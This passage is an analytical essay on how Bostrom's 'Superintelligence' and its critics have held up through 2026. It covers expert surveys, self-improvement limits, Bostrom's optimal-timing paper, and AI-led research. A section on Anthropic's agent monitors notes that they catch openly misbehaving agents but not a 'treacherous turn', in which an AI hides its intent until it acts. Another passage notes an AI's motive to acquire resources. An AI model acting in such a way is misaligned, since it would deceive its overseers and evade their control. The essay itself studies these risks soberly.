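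With this second complaint, Goertzel has found a gap in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom can't answer it with the orthogonality thesis, which is itself a claim about what is possible. The instrumental convergence thesis is about what is likely, but it assumes agents with final goals, and Goertzel rejects that assumption. When Bostrom discussed non-agent machines with Khatchadourian, he said only that a question-answering system might have "agent-like processes within it".

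Goertzel concludes instead that the future is open and uncertain, which is no reason to expect it to go well for us. Human minds developed in much the way he describes, and the Neanderthals did not survive our arrival, as Bostrom pointed out to Fitch. Goertzel's own colleagues were worried too. In the survey, participants from a conference he and Bostrom had organised gave, on average, a 24 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to existential catastrophe, while the most cited authors gave 8 per cent. Even an 8 per cent risk would justify a great deal of research, although catastrophe is unlikely on either estimate.

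### Did the alarm harm AI research?

AI researchers had reasons to fear bad publicity. Their field had been through two "AI winters", when funding fell after big promises failed. At the 2009 meeting on AI's long-term future, some panellists worried that even holding the discussion could raise unfounded alarm. According to Khatchadourian, many prominent researchers saw Bostrom's subject as a distraction from nearer problems. Ng, for example, was more worried about jobs. Goertzel feared direct restrictions on research. He read Bostrom as wanting to regulate advanced AI heavily, and perhaps to limit it to a small group of government-approved researchers.

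Brundage had nearly the opposite complaint, as he found little in the book about which technologies to slow down or how to do so. Goertzel's concern had some basis, since Bostrom does favour slowing dangerous technologies in principle, but the book contains nothing close to a plan for restricting research. Davis was more open to restrictions. He did not object to rules that would stop AI research well short of human intelligence, because he thought they would not affect anyone's work for the foreseeable future.

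Much of the alarm was about claims that Bostrom's book doesn't make. Brundage describes a run of opinion pieces that tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do. One, in Business Insider, gave seven reasons why intelligent robots would not kill us all. These writers missed the point that making advanced AI safe might take decades, so the work should begin while the machines are still weak. Ng's remarks also missed Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require AI to be evil or sentient. Ng told his interviewer that he saw no path to software turning "evil" and that few people he talked to thought the field was heading towards sentience.

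The book's discussion of the 2010 Flash Crash better illustrates what Bostrom feared. A large seller used a program that sold faster when trading volume was high, on the normally sound assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. That afternoon, other programs were passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, and the market briefly lost a trillion dollars. Bostrom stresses that these programs were not very intelligent and that superintelligence would be a different kind of threat. But the crash shows how a machine can do great damage by following a sensible-looking instruction after the assumption behind it has failed.

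Bostrom was partly to blame for the dramatic headlines, because he had compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. Khatchadourian thought the book had helped to polarise the debate. Bostrom was more careful in person. He told AI researchers at the Royal Society in 2015 that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. He later told Fitch that developers who felt they were being treated as villains might band together and deny that there was any risk, but he thought this had not happened.

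The evidence from 2015 supports him. Researchers applied for Musk's money instead of mocking it, and companies were hiring AI graduates so quickly that people worried about a talent shortage in universities. If the alarm was hurting the field, it wasn't through funding or recruitment. The complaint about distraction is harder to answer, and Bostrom had a similar worry. When Khatchadourian asked about researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he said he feared it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

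## How the afterword's account held up, 2016 to 2026

One forecast in the paperback was out of date before publication. In a table of game-playing programs in chapter 1, Bostrom wrote that computers might beat the human world champion at Go "in about a decade". DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, two weeks before the paperback went on sale in Australia. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called Lee the best player of the previous decade and wrote that the win had come "a decade earlier than many predicted".

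Bostrom got his date by extending a trend. By 2012 the Zen series of programs had reached 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur, and Go programs had been gaining about one dan a year. He wrote only about what might happen if that rate continued. Progress sped up because DeepMind added deep neural networks to the tree search that earlier programs used. The Go forecast is a better example of a new method overtaking a trend than Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, because Bostrom followed the field closely and expected the programs to succeed.

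AlphaGo's win was weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the program was specialized for Go. Bostrom had already drawn that lesson from chess, where a special-purpose algorithm was enough to do what people once thought would require a machine with broad powers of reasoning.

Bostrom wrote that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult does would in all likelihood already have human-level AI or be "a very short step" from it. Chatbots in 2026 handle ordinary language about as well as most educated adults, yet they still do some kinds of work much worse than people. Either they don't fully understand language or the remaining step is longer than Bostrom thought. The first explanation is consistent with his claim but would make it very hard to test.

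### Asking the experts again

In the month of the Go match, Oren Etzioni tried to settle how worried AI researchers were about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the field's main American association, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. Its one question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose "never".

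Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, in an article denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was surprised to find himself counted among the unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom and Müller had asked, and more than half of the most cited researchers who answered them gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

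Dafoe and Russell objected mainly that Etzioni had missed the book's reasoning. Bostrom wrote that "it is no part of the argument" that a breakthrough is near. His case rests on what a superintelligence might do and how long it would take to prepare for one. Dafoe and Russell also argued that by Etzioni's logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and Etzioni's reply of 2 November did not dispute it directly. He apologised for quoting an unnamed AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements. Dafoe and Russell went a little too far themselves when they suggested that his headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. The experts expected it to happen one day,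 which is a weaker claim than that nothing could prevent it.

The first ten years ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so the fellows were right not to choose that period. Only six of them chose the next period, which runs from 2026 to 2041.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give a reason to distrust such polls whatever their results. They argue that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly agree, or could agree, about the technology. These experts differ over how technological change works over long periods, including whether past trends will continue and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and described himself as "mildly depressed". If Fisher and Severini are right, a poll of computer scientists mainly collects their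 views on a question outside their training. Fisher and Severini want a broader idea of who counts as an expert, though a broader panel wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

They place Bostrom among the more cautious believers in transformation, because he treats it as likely rather than certain. But they suspect that a belief that history has a direction influenced *Superintelligence* anyway. They also warn that such a belief can help bring about what it predicts, since people who expect a transformation will compete to achieve it first.

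### Can a machine keep improving itself?

A more technical challenge came from Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, accepted most of Bostrom's framework and attacked the intelligence explosion. He started from Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance and let both grow with the system's intelligence, I:

rate of change in intelligence = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

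Here aI is the system's own effort to improve itself and b is the effort of outsiders. The number c sets how quickly improvement gets harder, and d is the difficulty at the start. If c is zero, intelligence grows exponentially. If c is above zero, b and d matter less as I grows, and the rate levels off at a/c, which is 10 units a year if a is 1 and c is 0.1. Benthall thought c might well be positive because a system would make the easy improvements first.

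He then asked how a machine could get better at prediction, which he took to be part of any kind of intelligence. He used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis, H, in the light of data, D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

The machine could do this calculation more accurately, but only until the result is exact. It could do it faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior beliefs, P(H), but it can't choose them intelligently without data. It could also get better data, which requires interacting with the world. Benthall concluded that a machine can't go far by rewriting its own code and would soon need more hardware and data. He thought policymakers should worry about access to data instead.

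Benthall admits that the argument isn't decisive, and it has two large gaps. One is that a limit tells us little unless we know how far away it is. Bostrom describes the same ideal reasoner in chapter 1 and explains why no computer could ever be one. A screen of a million pixels, each on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, more than all the computations that will ever take place in the observable universe. Practical AI is therefore a search for shortcuts, and perfect accuracy is too remote to put a useful cap on how much they could improve.

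The other gap is that Benthall expects the need for hardware and data to slow self-improvement, but Bostrom lists resources among the things that almost any capable agent would seek. A machine that needed more computers would therefore have a motive to get them. Even the steady growth in Benthall's model could be dangerous if the rate were high.

### Bostrom's changing worries

In his interview with Fitch, when Robin Hanson's 2016 book on brain emulations was still new, Bostrom gave three aims for *Superintelligence*. He wanted to draw attention to the risk, break the control problem into pieces that researchers could work on, and give readers a more realistic picture of the future. He already considered the first aim achieved, and thought the task now was to direct that attention well, recruit very good researchers and start thinking about policy.

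Bostrom was probably right that the attention had arrived, though his book was not its only source. According to Hassabis (2026), more than 200 million people watched the Go match. That is far more than could have read a dense philosophy book.

Bostrom also told Fitch that AI developers and safety researchers should ideally "fuse into just one community", and in one respect they did. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at FHI, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method began as safety research, and Ough writes that every major large language model now depends on it. This is close to what Bostrom had hoped for. The method also made the models more useful and so more profitable to develop.

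Relations with some investors worsened. Peter Thiel had repeatedly called Bostrom the Antichrist, according to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a 2023 LessWrong commentary. Marc Andreessen dismissed people who feared AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", as quoted by Fisher and Severini. These attacks resemble the hostile split that Bostrom told Fitch had not yet happened, although they came from investors rather than the research community.

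In 2023 Bostrom gave an interview to the British site UnHerd that some of his opponents took as a change of sides. He said he had begun to worry that concern about AI might overshoot. If attitudes kept moving as they had over the previous year, they could lead to something like a permanent ban, and he thought it would be "tragic" never to develop advanced AI. He added that a civilisation that waited a thousand years might first destroy itself some other way, perhaps with synthetic biology. He also said, when asked, that he regretted his focus on risk.

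A widely shared Twitter post presented this as repentance, but the rest of the interview makes that reading hard to defend. Bostrom spent roughly the first four-fifths of it on the dangers. He still thought an overshoot unlikely, and he said the best level of concern was "slightly greater than what we currently have". His regret seems to have been about emphasis. He said that for decades about 10,000 people had been building AI while about five had been thinking about how to control it, so additional warnings had been very valuable, but they became less so once many others were giving them.

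Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that never building advanced AI would be a catastrophe, but he thought underreaction was still much more likely than overreaction, and much more harmful. Events so far fit his view of which was more likely, since no permanent ban has followed and companies have kept building more capable systems.

FHI closed before most of this happened. On 16 April 2024, a short statement replaced its website, announcing the closure after 19 years and blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Ough notes that critics enjoyed pointing out that FHI had failed to foresee its closure.

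AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers by 2025 and had outgrown any single institute, so FHI's closure is poor evidence that the subject had declined. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006, described its method as finding a neglected topic, showing that researchers could make progress on it and then letting it go.

### When to build it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wanted the control problem solved before anyone built a superintelligence. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers how long it is worth waiting to build one. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, since about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to cure ageing. The paper had appeared by February, when the economics blog Marginal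 Revolution quoted its abstract (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

His simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

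(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If people gained only 20 years, so that they could expect 60 instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent.

Delaying the launch of superintelligence gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. With 40 years of life expectancy, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year. If the risk today were 20 per cent, a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile only if it brought the risk down to about 18 per cent. Very fast safety progress favours a short wait, because the danger soon passes, and very slow progress favours launching early, because waiting achieves little. Progress between these extremes favours the longest delays, though in most cases they are still under ten years. Bostrom concludes that developers should often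 move quickly to the point where they could launch and then pause briefly, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who names Bostrom as one of his main influences, called the paper an argument for accelerating AI and found that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says in his defence that he examines only one moral perspective, which counts the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the interests of possible future people for later work.

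That choice matters more than anything else in the model. At the present death rate, about 62 million people die during a year's delay. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10^58 lives. If each of those counts as much as a present life, a year's delay is worth it for any reduction in existential risk greater than about 6 in 10^51, provided that waiting doesn't create other dangers. The book's case for caution and the paper's case for speed are consistent, but a reader who wants to act on them has to decide how much future people count. Bostrom doesn't make that decision in the paper, and Häggström has reason to fear that people will quote the 97 per cent figure without its condition.

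### AI research by AI in 2026

The intelligence explosion was theoretical when the paperback came out, but researchers can now measure part of it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in more detail (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. The share that Claude led had been below 1 per cent in February. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent.

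The rise is striking even if the ratings are generous, as they may be when a company uses its own model to assess that model's work. But the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to supervise what it leads.

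Anthropic also released figures on how it monitors its AI agents, which are relevant to Bostrom's control problem. In August, one system checked more than a billion actions before they happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly 50 of them reach a human reviewer. These systems are working examples of the tripwires Bostrom described, and they can catch an agent that misbehaves openly. They offer less protection against his treacherous turn, in which the agent does nothing suspicious beforehand.

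Better evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The study covered only one task, with a clear numerical target, which is the kind that suits AI best. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned the same month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

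Models do much worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's gain.

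One invention is limited evidence about research in general, and a model that fails at this today may succeed within months. Researchers writing for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology also found that agents lacked the creativity and judgement for open-ended research, though they say better training could fix this. Even then, they expect that shortages of computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments could slow progress. Benthall thought a self-improving machine would run short of the same two resources, computing power and data. The researchers add that there may be other bottlenecks nobody has noticed, because nothing has yet moved fast enough to run into them.
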